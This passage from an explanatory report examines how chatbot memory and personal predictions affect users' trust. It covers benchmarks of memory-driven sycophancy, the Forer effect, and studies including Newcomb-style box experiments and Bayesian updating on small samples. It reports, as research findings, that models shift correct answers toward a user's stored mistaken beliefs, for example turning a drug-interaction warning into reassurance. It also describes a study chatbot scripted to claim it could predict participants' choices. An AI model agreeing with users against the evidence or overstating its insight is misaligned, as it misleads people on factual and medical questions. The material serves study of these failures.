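The same tendency helps when the user is right. In another version of MIST, the simulated users understood the key point behind the correct answer. With notes from those conversations, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 38–43% of the science questions and 72–87% of the moral questions that it had got wrong on its own.

GPT-5.2 gets about 12% of the science questions wrong by itself, so correcting 40% of those errors would add nearly five points of accuracy. Notes of a mistaken belief lower its accuracy by about two points. By this rough estimate, memory would improve accuracy on these questions if the stored beliefs were right more than about a third of the time. The estimate is probably too favourable to memory, because people rarely ask a chatbot about things they already understand.

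Memory can be essential when the answer to a question depends on the user. If the woman with the sore knee asks only which painkiller to buy, a note about her blood pressure tablets may be the most important thing in the prompt. PersistBench includes 100 questions that require the model to use its notes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use them fully on 2% of these questions, and Llama 4 Maverick failed on 59%.

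Removing all of a chatbot's memories can make its answers much less accurate than filtering them selectively. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on MemSyco-Bench. In the filter, a second model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and classifies the question as objective or personal. The software then keeps, drops or rewrites the memory, for instance by adding that it records a belief and not an established fact. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.0% accuracy with the filter and 13.5% with no memories.

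Much of that gap comes from the benchmark's design, because some of its tasks are about using the user's preferences. The filter also reduced sycophancy on the factual questions for all four small open models in the study. But it was not clearly better than rewriting every note, and it did little when a note conflicted with evidence in the prompt.

Crude filters can discard useful notes along with harmful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only notes whose wording was similar enough to the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%.

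Changing what the software stores looks more promising. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and, for each, separately tested how well the system recalled facts from long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Science sycophancy | Moral sycophancy | Recall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
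| Notes drawn from both sides of the conversation | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries reduced sycophancy the most without harming recall, but the researchers' version had no way to reconcile old summaries with new information. Their method of including the assistant's side of the conversation also mixed up who had said what. One note recorded that the user favoured breaking up by text message and also thought breakups should happen in person.

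Warnings in the prompt can also lower accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy on tasks that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, so a user who double-checks an answer this way may get a less accurate one.

Ning and colleagues' own method, MemAdapter, has the model consider when each note could mislead, decide what the note may influence in the current question, and check its answer against the evidence before giving it. With GPT-5.6-sol and Mem0, MemAdapter raised average accuracy on MemSyco-Bench from 64.5% to 87.1%, but accuracy on the personalisation task fell from 72.3% to 68.7%.

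### Errors that match what the user already thinks

A small average loss of accuracy can still be a problem for calibration if it falls on the answers a user is least likely to question. Suppose the woman has told her assistant that over-the-counter painkillers are safe with any other medicine. Months later she asks about ibuprofen, and a stored note of that belief changes the answer from a warning to reassurance. Because the reply matches her belief, it may feel like independent confirmation, even though her own remark was the source.

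If this kind of agreement makes people more confident, they will be most confident on some of the questions where memory has made the assistant less accurate. This is an inference from the models' behavior, since the experiments scored the models' answers but did not measure users' confidence in them.

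## Why predictions about oneself seem right

A prediction can seem right to the person it describes even if the system that made it had no information about them. Some predictions are so general that they fit almost everyone, and others come true because people act in line with them. In both cases, a user may credit the assistant with knowledge it doesn't have.

A description can seem personal even when it fits almost everyone. Suppose an assistant that has chatted with a woman for a year tells her that she tends to be critical of herself and sometimes wonders whether she made the right decision. She recognises herself at once and credits the year of chats. In the 1940s, a psychologist gave almost the same two statements to a class of 39 students, and 38 of them marked each one as true.

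### One sketch for a whole class

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer reports that he told his introductory psychology class about a personality test he had written, and the students asked to take it. A week later he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All 39 sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book he had found at a newsstand. The class had a quiz that day, so he could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion and keep them from seeing each other's sketches.

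The students rated the sketch and the test from 0 to 5, then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain.

| Rating | Students who gave it to the sketch | Students who gave it to the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (perfect) | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.26** | **4.31** |

The students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average. Only two accepted all 13, so at least 14 students called the sketch perfect without agreeing with everything in it. Some statements were accepted by far fewer students than others. For example, only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

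Psychologists now call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum. The students were mostly right that the statements described them, since most people criticise themselves and have doubts, but they wrongly concluded that the test had revealed something about them.

Forer was especially worried that people who accept a statement about themselves go on to trust its source. Students who accepted more of the statements rated the sketch higher, but their ratings of the test showed no such pattern. The student who liked the sketch least accepted five statements and gave it a 2, yet still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that once a sketch fits well enough, people approve of the whole instrument. The evidence for this is thin, because 38 of the 39 students rated the test 4 or 5, and a pattern would be hard to see with so little variation. Still, a user who reasons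 the same way could come to trust an assistant's medical answers because of a remark that would have suited anyone.

Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer told the students that he had erased the names from their rating sheets and asked them to write down the ratings they had given. Of the 32 students present, 16 had originally given the sketch a 5, but only eight recalled doing so. Nobody remembered rating the sketch higher than they had, whereas their memories of how they had rated the test showed no general trend. Forer thought the students were protecting their self-esteem. If he was right, people who discover that a system has misled them may underestimate how much they once believed it.

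### What makes a general statement more convincing

Later researchers repeated the experiment with many variations, and *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the results. In one variation, Snyder and Larson (1972) told some students that a sketch was written specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The text was equally general in both cases, but students who thought it was about them found it more accurate. Several later experiments had the same result. Two others found no significant difference, though the trend was mostly in the same direction. A chatbot that refers to a user's past conversations implies that its remarks are specifically for her, even when they aren't.

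In nearly every study, people also accept favourable sketches of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. The one exception relied on judges' readings of participants' comments, and two later studies that asked participants for ratings directly found the usual preference. It's hard to tell how much of this preference is vanity, because rewriting a favourable statement as an unfavourable one also changes how many people it is true of. The favourable version may be true of more people.

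The experiments that Dickson and Kelly reviewed offer only limited support for the idea that a prestigious source strengthens the effect, although a more recent summary in *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* lists a scientific source and a professional procedure among the influences on it. In one comparison, people gave average ratings of 4.38 to a sketch from a psychologist and 4.05 to one from inexperienced students, which the researchers considered about equally good. Whether a sketch appeared to come from a computer or a person also made no significant difference. Status mattered mainly when the feedback was unfavourable, since people accepted criticism more readily from someone they looked up to.

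In a 1973 experiment, people filled in a short, medium or long questionnaire before receiving a general sketch. Those who filled in the short one rated the sketch's accuracy and depth most highly. This is weak evidence about chatbots, which gather personal data in a very different way, but it counts against the idea that people automatically find a description more convincing when it seems to rest on more data.

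A scientific explanation may influence people's beliefs about a method more than a psychic one does. In *Fake science*, participants watched a staged demonstration in which a performer appeared to use psychological techniques to work out which hand held a coin. They were unsure beforehand whether such techniques worked. Afterwards they believed more strongly that the techniques could reveal the coin's location, and people's thoughts in other situations. In earlier experiments, similar tricks presented as psychic powers did not change people's beliefs about the paranormal. A company that explains its assistant's insights in terms of machine learning may therefore gain more from a lucky guess than a fortune-teller would.

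People still don't believe everything they are told about themselves. Dickson and Kelly object to the word "gullible", since people accept the statements largely because they are true and often have little trouble rejecting a specific statement that is false. When Greene asked students in a 1977 study whether a general sketch described them as unique individuals, they said it was accurate but would suit their classmates just as well. In a later study, students rated general feedback as more accurate than their real test results, but less specific to them.

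People can therefore notice that a statement would fit anyone, but they may need someone to ask them whether it would. The woman could ask how many other people would recognise themselves in her assistant's remark, which is a question about base rates. A researcher could check more directly by showing the woman remarks written for other users.

### Invented predictions about investors

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) adds AI as a new kind of source in these experiments. The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of the 238 who completed the study and passed its attention checks. Participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI model, astrology and personality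 psychology.

The researchers had written the predictions in advance, and none depended on the participant's answers or play. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the rest read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. The three predictions were much the same apart from an introduction to suit each source.

Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The prediction is accurate" on a scale from 1 to 7. The baseline score for validity, meaning how accurate and convincing they found a prediction, was 5.10. This is the statistical model's estimate for a woman with a bachelor's degree who received a positive prediction from the AI, not the average for all 238 participants. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower, which would put the same woman at 3.91, just below the midpoint of the scale.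 Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the invented predictions convincing, but their figures support this much better for positive predictions than for negative ones.

The reason for the gap is uncertain. People may like good news, or more of them may already have thought of themselves as rational than as impulsive. Lee's master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), analyses the gap in more detail and finds that positive predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful. It uses the same 238 participants, so it is not independent support.

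The participants were more cautious about the source than Forer's students had been. They rated the AI prediction 0.23 points higher for personalisation than for validity, but 0.91 points lower for the reliability of its source. They could feel that a prediction described them well while having less confidence in the system behind it.

Lee and colleagues' participants also rated the astrological prediction 0.66 points less valid than the AI one, but rated the prediction from personality psychology about as valid as the AI one. By contrast, *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity* (Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová, 2020) found that the source made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought a profile was. In its two experiments, 965 adults were shown the same general profile, attributed to either astrologers or psychologists. The results may differ because each of these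 adults saw only one source, whereas Lee and colleagues' participants could compare all three. People may discount astrology more when they see it next to a scientific-sounding alternative.

### Who believes the predictions

In Lee and colleagues' study, people with stronger paranormal beliefs found the AI predictions more valid. The effect was modest. People who scored 20 points higher on the paranormal belief scale, where scores in this group ran from 15 to 95, rated the predictions' validity about 0.4 points higher on average. People who liked AI also found its predictions more valid.

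People who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI one too, which the researchers interpret as a kind of superstition. A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that each participant read almost the same claim three times. Someone who already thought of herself as a rational investor had reason to accept it every time, whatever she thought of astrology or AI.

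Lee and colleagues measured analytic thinking with trick questions and a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking hard, and detected no effect on how valid participants found the AI predictions. More analytic participants rated the predictions slightly more valid, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.065). By contrast, Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová found that people who scored better on similar trick questions were less likely to accept the general profile. Analytic thinking accounted for only about 4–6% of the differences in acceptance between people (correlations of −0.25 and −0.20).

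The researchers also tried to make some participants think more analytically, first by instructing them to think carefully and then by adding a word puzzle. Neither changed how accurate participants found the profile. However, these participants did not report thinking significantly more carefully than the control group, so the experiments can't show whether careful thinking would have helped. They do suggest that a simple reminder to think is not enough.

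### When the description has some basis

Most chatbots have some real information about their users, which makes users' approval of a prediction harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 participants rated the accuracy of their personality scores from a chatbot and from a questionnaire, and gave both about 4 out of 5 on average. But the two sets of scores differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. Participants who rated one set as accurate also tended to rate the other as accurate.

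A rating of 4 out of 5 is therefore a poor guide to a profile's accuracy. Forer's students gave an astrology text a similar rating, 4.26 out of 5, although the scales and questions differed. The chatbot study had no group that received made-up scores, so we can't tell how much of the approval was due to accurate descriptions.

Users object to some descriptions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chat histories. The users were mostly curious, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, sometimes because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. As in the older experiments, people can reject a specific claim that doesn't fit, but they are most likely to give a system unwarranted credit for remarks that are too general to be wrong.

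### Acting in line with a prediction

A prediction can also change the person it describes. Dickson and Kelly discuss a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and the desire for change. Those given the "high" profile then rated themselves higher on these traits in a personality questionnaire. Anyone who compared the profiles with the questionnaires would have thought the astrologer had some skill. It's unclear whether the participants also behaved differently. Lee's thesis proposes an experiment to test whether AI predictions change how people invest.

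Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, measured behaviour directly in experiments with 1,305 people. They adapted Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B.

Before the participant chooses, an AI system has supposedly predicted the choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction and can't change what is in the box.

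| | The AI predicted "only Box B" | The AI predicted "both boxes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1 more. Taking only Box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, means giving up a guaranteed dollar. People might do this if they think the AI has predicted their choice, because leaving Box A would then suggest that Box B is full.

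The AI made no real predictions. In the first study, 41 of 100 people left the dollar behind when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in Box B. In the second, 42–45% left it behind with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado report an odds ratio of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

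The combined odds ratio of 3.39 compares odds, not percentages, so it does not mean that people were 3.39 times as likely to give up the dollar. In the first study, the odds of one-boxing were 41 to 59 (0.69) with the AI and 26 to 74 (0.35) with the wheel, a ratio of about 2. The ratio in the second study was about 4, so the size of the effect varied considerably.

The paper also reports that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Across both studies, 42.9% of people in the AI groups gave up $1, so the average loss in those groups was 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 available if Box B was always full, or 42.9% of the $1 available if it was always empty. These figures compare the AI groups with people who always take both boxes. Some people also gave up the dollar when a random device was in charge, so the AI caused only part of the loss.

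### Believing in an accuracy that nobody has shown

In the second study, participants estimated how often the AI would correctly predict their choice if they played 100 times. Their average answer was about 62%, although they had no information about its accuracy and had not yet seen whether it was right. Participants who had the random generator instead said about 50%, which was correct.

Before making their choice, some participants in this study's AI condition had an eight-exchange conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. It asked about a recent expensive purchase, their attitudes to luck and risk, and how they would cope with regret. The researchers had instructed it to make participants feel that it understood them, to describe their personality at the end, and to claim that it now knew what they would do.

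The conversation made no detectable difference. Participants who had it put the AI's accuracy at 62.9%, compared with 62.1% for those who did not, and 42% of them took only Box B, compared with 45% of the others. The word "AI" seems to have produced most of the effect by itself. The experiments did not use anyone's stored memories, email or other records, so they can't rule out that months of real personal context would have more influence than a short chat.

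Belief in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the choices either. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that people reason differently about the choice. Some treat their choice as evidence of what the AI has already predicted, while others treat the contents of the box as fixed and take the extra dollar.

Some philosophers consider the first kind of reasoning perfectly rational, and Naito and Shirado don't describe one-boxing as irrational in itself. But whether it pays depends on how accurate the AI is. If *p* is the chance that the AI has predicted the choice correctly, the expected winnings under this reasoning are:

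only Box B: 3*p*

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Taking only Box B is better when *p* is above two-thirds. At the average estimate of 62%, taking only Box B would be worth $1.86 and taking both boxes $2.14. So to choose only Box B, even people who reason this way needed more confidence in the AI than the average participant had. Some individuals may have been that confident, and one-boxers were also more willing to take risks.

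Others may have misunderstood the game, despite passing a comprehension check. One participant expected the AI to predict the cautious choice, taking both boxes, and so took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that choice, Box B would have been empty and the participant would have won nothing. A few answers like this aren't enough to show how common the confusion was, but they do show that one-boxing isn't always a sign of faith in the AI.

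### Human experts had a larger effect

Another study, with 303 people, used imaginary situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a company has interviewed the participant and used an AI to predict whether they will also attend an interview elsewhere. It makes offers only to candidates the AI predicts won't attend. The company has already decided by the time the participant chooses whether to go to the other interview, so turning it down can't improve their chances at the first company.

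Across three such scenarios, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had made it, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, and people gave somewhat more weight to a human's prediction. Some participants said they distrusted AI or did not want a company to use it for hiring. Because the answers had no consequences, participants might choose differently if a real job were at stake.

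### How a fixed prediction became more accurate

In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted and what they had won. Regardless of what the participants did, the AI predicted "only Box B" every time for half of them and "both boxes" every time for the others.

Even so, its predictions became more accurate, matching people's choices 50.7% of the time in the first round and 59.2% in the fifth. All of the improvement came from the group in which the system always predicted "both boxes". By the last round, only 30.6% of that group still took Box B alone, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time. In the other group, it was right about half the time throughout.

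Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that brings about the outcome it predicts. It can happen even if nobody believes the prediction. Because the system always predicted "both boxes", Box B was always empty, and people who chose it alone won nothing. Many of them learned to take both boxes for the guaranteed dollar, which made the prediction correct. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy might have thought the system was learning more about them.

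The paper reports that participants' estimates of the system's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% on average, but the two groups differed. In its regression results, the estimates rose from about 56% to 60% in the group where the predictions became more accurate, and fell from about 59% to 54% in the other. Participants did respond to what they saw, but in the last round the groups' estimates differed much less than the actual accuracy did.

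A personal assistant could produce the same illusion. Suppose it tells the woman on Wednesday that she usually skips her Thursday run when work is busy, and offers to move the run to the weekend. She agrees, and the prediction comes true. She might well have gone running if the assistant had said nothing, so the result is weak evidence that it can predict her behaviour. A better test would record the assistant's predictions without showing them to her, and count how many come true.

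## What a few correct predictions can show

Suppose the woman does keep such a record, and the assistant's first three predictions about her come true. By the ordinary rules of probability, this justifies only a small rise in confidence, even though three out of three feels like strong evidence. It justifies a larger rise if a guesser would probably have got the predictions wrong.

### Adding three successes to a prior

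Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence. When every prediction is either right or wrong, the usual version is called Beta–Bernoulli updating, and it needs only one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = (*Sp* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is the accuracy she expected beforehand, *S* is the weight she gives that expectation, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and failed predictions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the prior as a set of imagined past successes and failures. With *p* = 0.70 and *S* = 10, the woman starts as if she had already seen seven correct predictions and three wrong ones. After three real successes, the count is 10 correct out of 13, so her estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.77. If the fourth prediction fails, her estimate drops to 10 out of 14, or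 0.71, which is close to where it started.

There is no single correct value of *S*. Biswas and colleagues used 5, 10 and 20 as fallbacks when participants' own answers did not yield a usable figure. Starting from 0.70, three successes raise the estimate to 0.81 if *S* is 5, 0.77 if it is 10 and 0.74 if it is 20. *S*, the weight given to the prior, should be high if the prior is based on a published test of similar predictions and low if it is a hunch.

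Someone with no idea what to expect can use a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to setting *p* = 0.5 and *S* = 2, so three correct predictions out of three give an estimated accuracy of 4/5, or 0.80. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.99, so the assistant could still be wrong more often than it is right.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this kind of interval for small tests of language models. The more common error bar depends on the square root of *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*, where *a* is the observed accuracy and *n* the number of questions. When every answer is right, *a* is 1 and the error bar has zero width, which would wrongly suggest that three correct answers out of three prove the system perfect. In the paper's simulations, the common method's 95% intervals contained the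 true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

All of this assumes that the assistant's accuracy stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a change to the model, its instructions or its search system can make earlier evidence less relevant. Some of a year's correct predictions may have come from a model that the company has since replaced.

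### How many errors a perfect record can hide

A second calculation needs no prior. If an assistant's error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* independent predictions right in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves open at the 95% level:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an assistant gets three out of three predictions right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 63%. An assistant that was wrong 63% of the time would still get three in a row right about one time in twenty.

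| Correct predictions, no errors | Estimated accuracy, prior 0.70 with weight 10 | Estimated accuracy, flat prior | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.925 | 0.97 | 9.5% |

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small medical trials, where doctors may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because none of the first few patients had a bad reaction. Surgeons have a shortcut, 3 ÷ *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for series of more than 30 patients. With only three cases, the shortcut gives a bound of 100%, which doesn't rule out any rate.

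The bound is a worst case and can be far from the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The shortcut puts the risk at up to 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and when Winkler and colleagues built that into a prior, the estimated risk for the next patient was 0.022%. They also object to using a flat prior here, because it gives even odds that more than half of patients will react. The woman should likewise use whatever she knows about similar assistants, since three successes alone can rule out only failure rates above 63%.

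### Easy guesses and hard ones

So far every correct prediction has counted the same, although some are much easier than others. Imagine two assistants. One is right 90% of the time about things the user has never told it. The other guesses, so its statements are right only as often as they are true of people in general. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a correct statement is from the first assistant than from the second:

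likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ base rate

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20% chance that she has the first kind of assistant, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each confirmed statement multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The base rates below are invented, and she has told the assistant none of these things.

| Confirmed statement | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Product so far | Chance that it is the 90% assistant |
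| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | 1 | 20% |
| She often criticises herself | 80% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| She dreads phone calls | 60% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| She is training for a half-marathon | 10% | 9 | 15 | 79% |

The first two correct predictions together barely change the odds, and most of the increase comes from the third. A statement as general as those in Forer's sketch, which nearly everyone accepts, would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leave the odds about the same. Rare claims are also riskier for the assistant. If the woman were not training for a race, the third statement would divide the odds by 9, and the chance would fall from 30% to under 5%.

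The calculation works only if the alternative is that the assistant was guessing. If it had found the race in its notes, the correct prediction would not be evidence of whether it can predict things it hasn't been told.

The result also depends on the starting chance, and 20% may be too high. Most of the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built predicted individuals little better than demographics did. If the starting chance is 2%, the same three correct predictions raise it to only 24%.

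Very strong evidence for a claim can still leave it unlikely, as in a real case that Winkler and colleagues describe. A newborn named Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues estimated that a healthy baby had a 1 in 14,000 chance of testing positive, so the result multiplied the odds of disease by about 14,000. But only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, so the probability that Casey had it was only 5.3%.

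### Forgotten misses

People rarely keep a full record of what an assistant has told them about themselves. Suppose an assistant made eight predictions about the woman and she remembers only the three that came true. With a prior of 0.70 and a weight of 10, her estimate of its accuracy would be 0.77 if she counted only those three, but 0.56 if she also counted the five misses. An assistant that is right half the time has a 12.5% chance of getting three out of three predictions right, but an 86% chance of getting at least three right out of eight.

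Collecting more predictions does not correct this kind of mistake. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a version of the updating formula in which successes and failures can have different weights. After many predictions, the estimate settles at:

long-run estimate = *rw*ₛ ÷ (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f)

where *r* is the true accuracy and *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the weights on successes and failures. If the woman notices every hit but only one miss in five, the weights are in effect 1 and 0.2. An assistant that is right half the time will then seem to be right 83% of the time, however long she uses it. The bias can also run the other way, and Guo and Yang report that most people in their drone experiment gave failures more weight.

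Selection also happens between users. If a guessing assistant made the three statements in the table to a million people, and the traits were unrelated, about 48,000 would find all three true (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.048). Those people have a striking story to tell, while the rest have little reason to mention the guesses they got.

### Predictions that share a source

Suppose the assistant works out that the woman is training for a half-marathon, then says that she owns several pairs of running shoes, gets up early on Sundays and worries about her knee. If all four statements are true, that is closer to one success than four. The relevant base rate for each later statement is how often it is true of people training for a half-marathon. If only 20% of people get up early on Sundays but 60% of these runners do, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5.

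Researchers who test language models have the same difficulty with reading-comprehension questions. Bowyer and colleagues point out that several questions may concern one passage, and a model that understands the passage will probably get most of them right. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty predictions carry about as much information as three independent ones.

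Memory also links a chatbot's answers to one another, because one note can affect many later answers. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a model is to complete a series of future tasks without an error. They limit their method to chats with no memory of earlier sessions, because such memory would break the assumption that the tasks are independent.

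### From habits to medicine

The woman mostly wants to know about ibuprofen, and her evidence is about phone calls and running. How far it carries over depends on whether assistants that are good at predicting habits are also better at medicine. The arithmetic is simple:

rise in expected medical accuracy = rise in the chance that it predicts habits well × difference in medical accuracy between good and bad predictors of habits

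The three confirmed statements raised the chance that the assistant is a good predictor of her habits by 59 percentage points, from 20% to 79%. Suppose she initially expected it to get 75% of medical questions right. If good predictors of habits score 25 points higher on medical questions than poor predictors, her estimate should rise by about 15 points, to 90%. If they score 2.5 points higher, it should rise to about 76%. If they score no higher, it should stay at 75%, even if she has become certain that the assistant knows her habits.

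Biswas and colleagues take the last case as their standard, so a rational user starts over with each unrelated task. That may be slightly too strict, because a better underlying model could plausibly improve both abilities. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat broad fields such as law and coding as largely independent, but assume that success in one programming language is informative about success in another. These are modelling choices, and neither group measured how closely a chatbot's ability to guess a user's habits is linked to its ability to give medical advice.

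The link is probably weak, even apart from the lack of pharmacology in the assistant's notes about her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning they vary widely between tasks. Performance can differ even between tasks that sound alike. Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an older model, of 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths like the first test and the rest like the second would get right answers 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them 59% of the time.

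*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how a better model can lead to worse results. In its hypothetical example, two models are perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its user asks it only for arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user reasonably concludes that it can do all mathematics, and so gets more wrong answers than the first user. People seem prone to this inference, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

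Testing the assistant on medicine itself would be better evidence, although an average score can still hide weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, with pylons at the questions it can answer reliably. If 2-metre and 8-metre spans alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the 8-metre spans. Similarly, users' questions may fall in wide gaps in a model's knowledge more often than the average gap would suggest.

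One kind of correct prediction does bear on the ibuprofen question. If the assistant correctly names her blood pressure tablets, she learns that it has a fact it needs for a safe answer. She still doesn't know whether it will use that fact correctly.

### The law of small numbers

Even people with statistical training expect too much from small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, reprinted from 1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at two professional meetings about an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result. The psychologists estimated the chance that a further 10 people, when analysed separately, would also give a significant result. Their median answer was 85%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the chance is a little under half.

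The paper's title plays on the law of large numbers, under which a large random sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Believers in the "law of small numbers" expect the same of a small sample. In *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, Rabin (2000) recounts another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, about two hospitals with roughly 45 and 15 births a day. Undergraduates were asked which hospital recorded more days over a year on which more than 60% of the babies born were boys. The smaller hospital would have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, but 22% of the students chose the smaller hospital and 56% thought the numbers would be about the same.

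Rabin models how this mistake affects people's judgments of experts. The person in his model treats an expert's successes and failures like balls drawn from a small urn and not put back, so each success makes the next one seem less likely. If the urn holds four balls, an average financial analyst, who does well in half of all years, has two good balls and two bad ones, while a talented analyst has three good balls and one bad one.

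| Chance of two good years in a row | Average analyst | Talented analyst | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In reality | 1/4 | 9/16 | 2.25 |
| According to the believer | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3 |

Two good years are some evidence that an analyst is talented, but the believer overestimates the strength of that evidence because he underestimates how often an average analyst gets lucky twice. If he initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the analyst is talented, he raises his estimate to 43% after two good years, when the correct figure is 36%. A user would make the same error if he thought an assistant that was only guessing could hardly be right twice in a row.

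The bias reverses with large samples. In paid experiments reported in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017), participants overestimated how often a short run of coin flips would split evenly, but underestimated how closely a large sample would match the true rate. The same person could therefore read too much into a chatbot's three good guesses and too little into its results on a thousand-question test.

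Rabin's model also predicts that people will see differences in skill where there are none. If every analyst is average, some will still have two good years, and the believer will conclude that those analysts are talented and may pay for their advice. Someone choosing between chatbots could make the same mistake. If she tries four assistants on three questions each, and every assistant is right half the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one will get all three right.

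## How users' confidence changes as they see successes and failures

When people learn after every answer whether an AI system was right, they revise their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but on average only about half as much as Bayesian updating requires. They also carry part of their confidence into new tasks, where the system may be much better or worse.

### Ten questions on each of three tasks

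The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which 240 US adults did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. They checked the grammar of sentences, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied between participants. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions.

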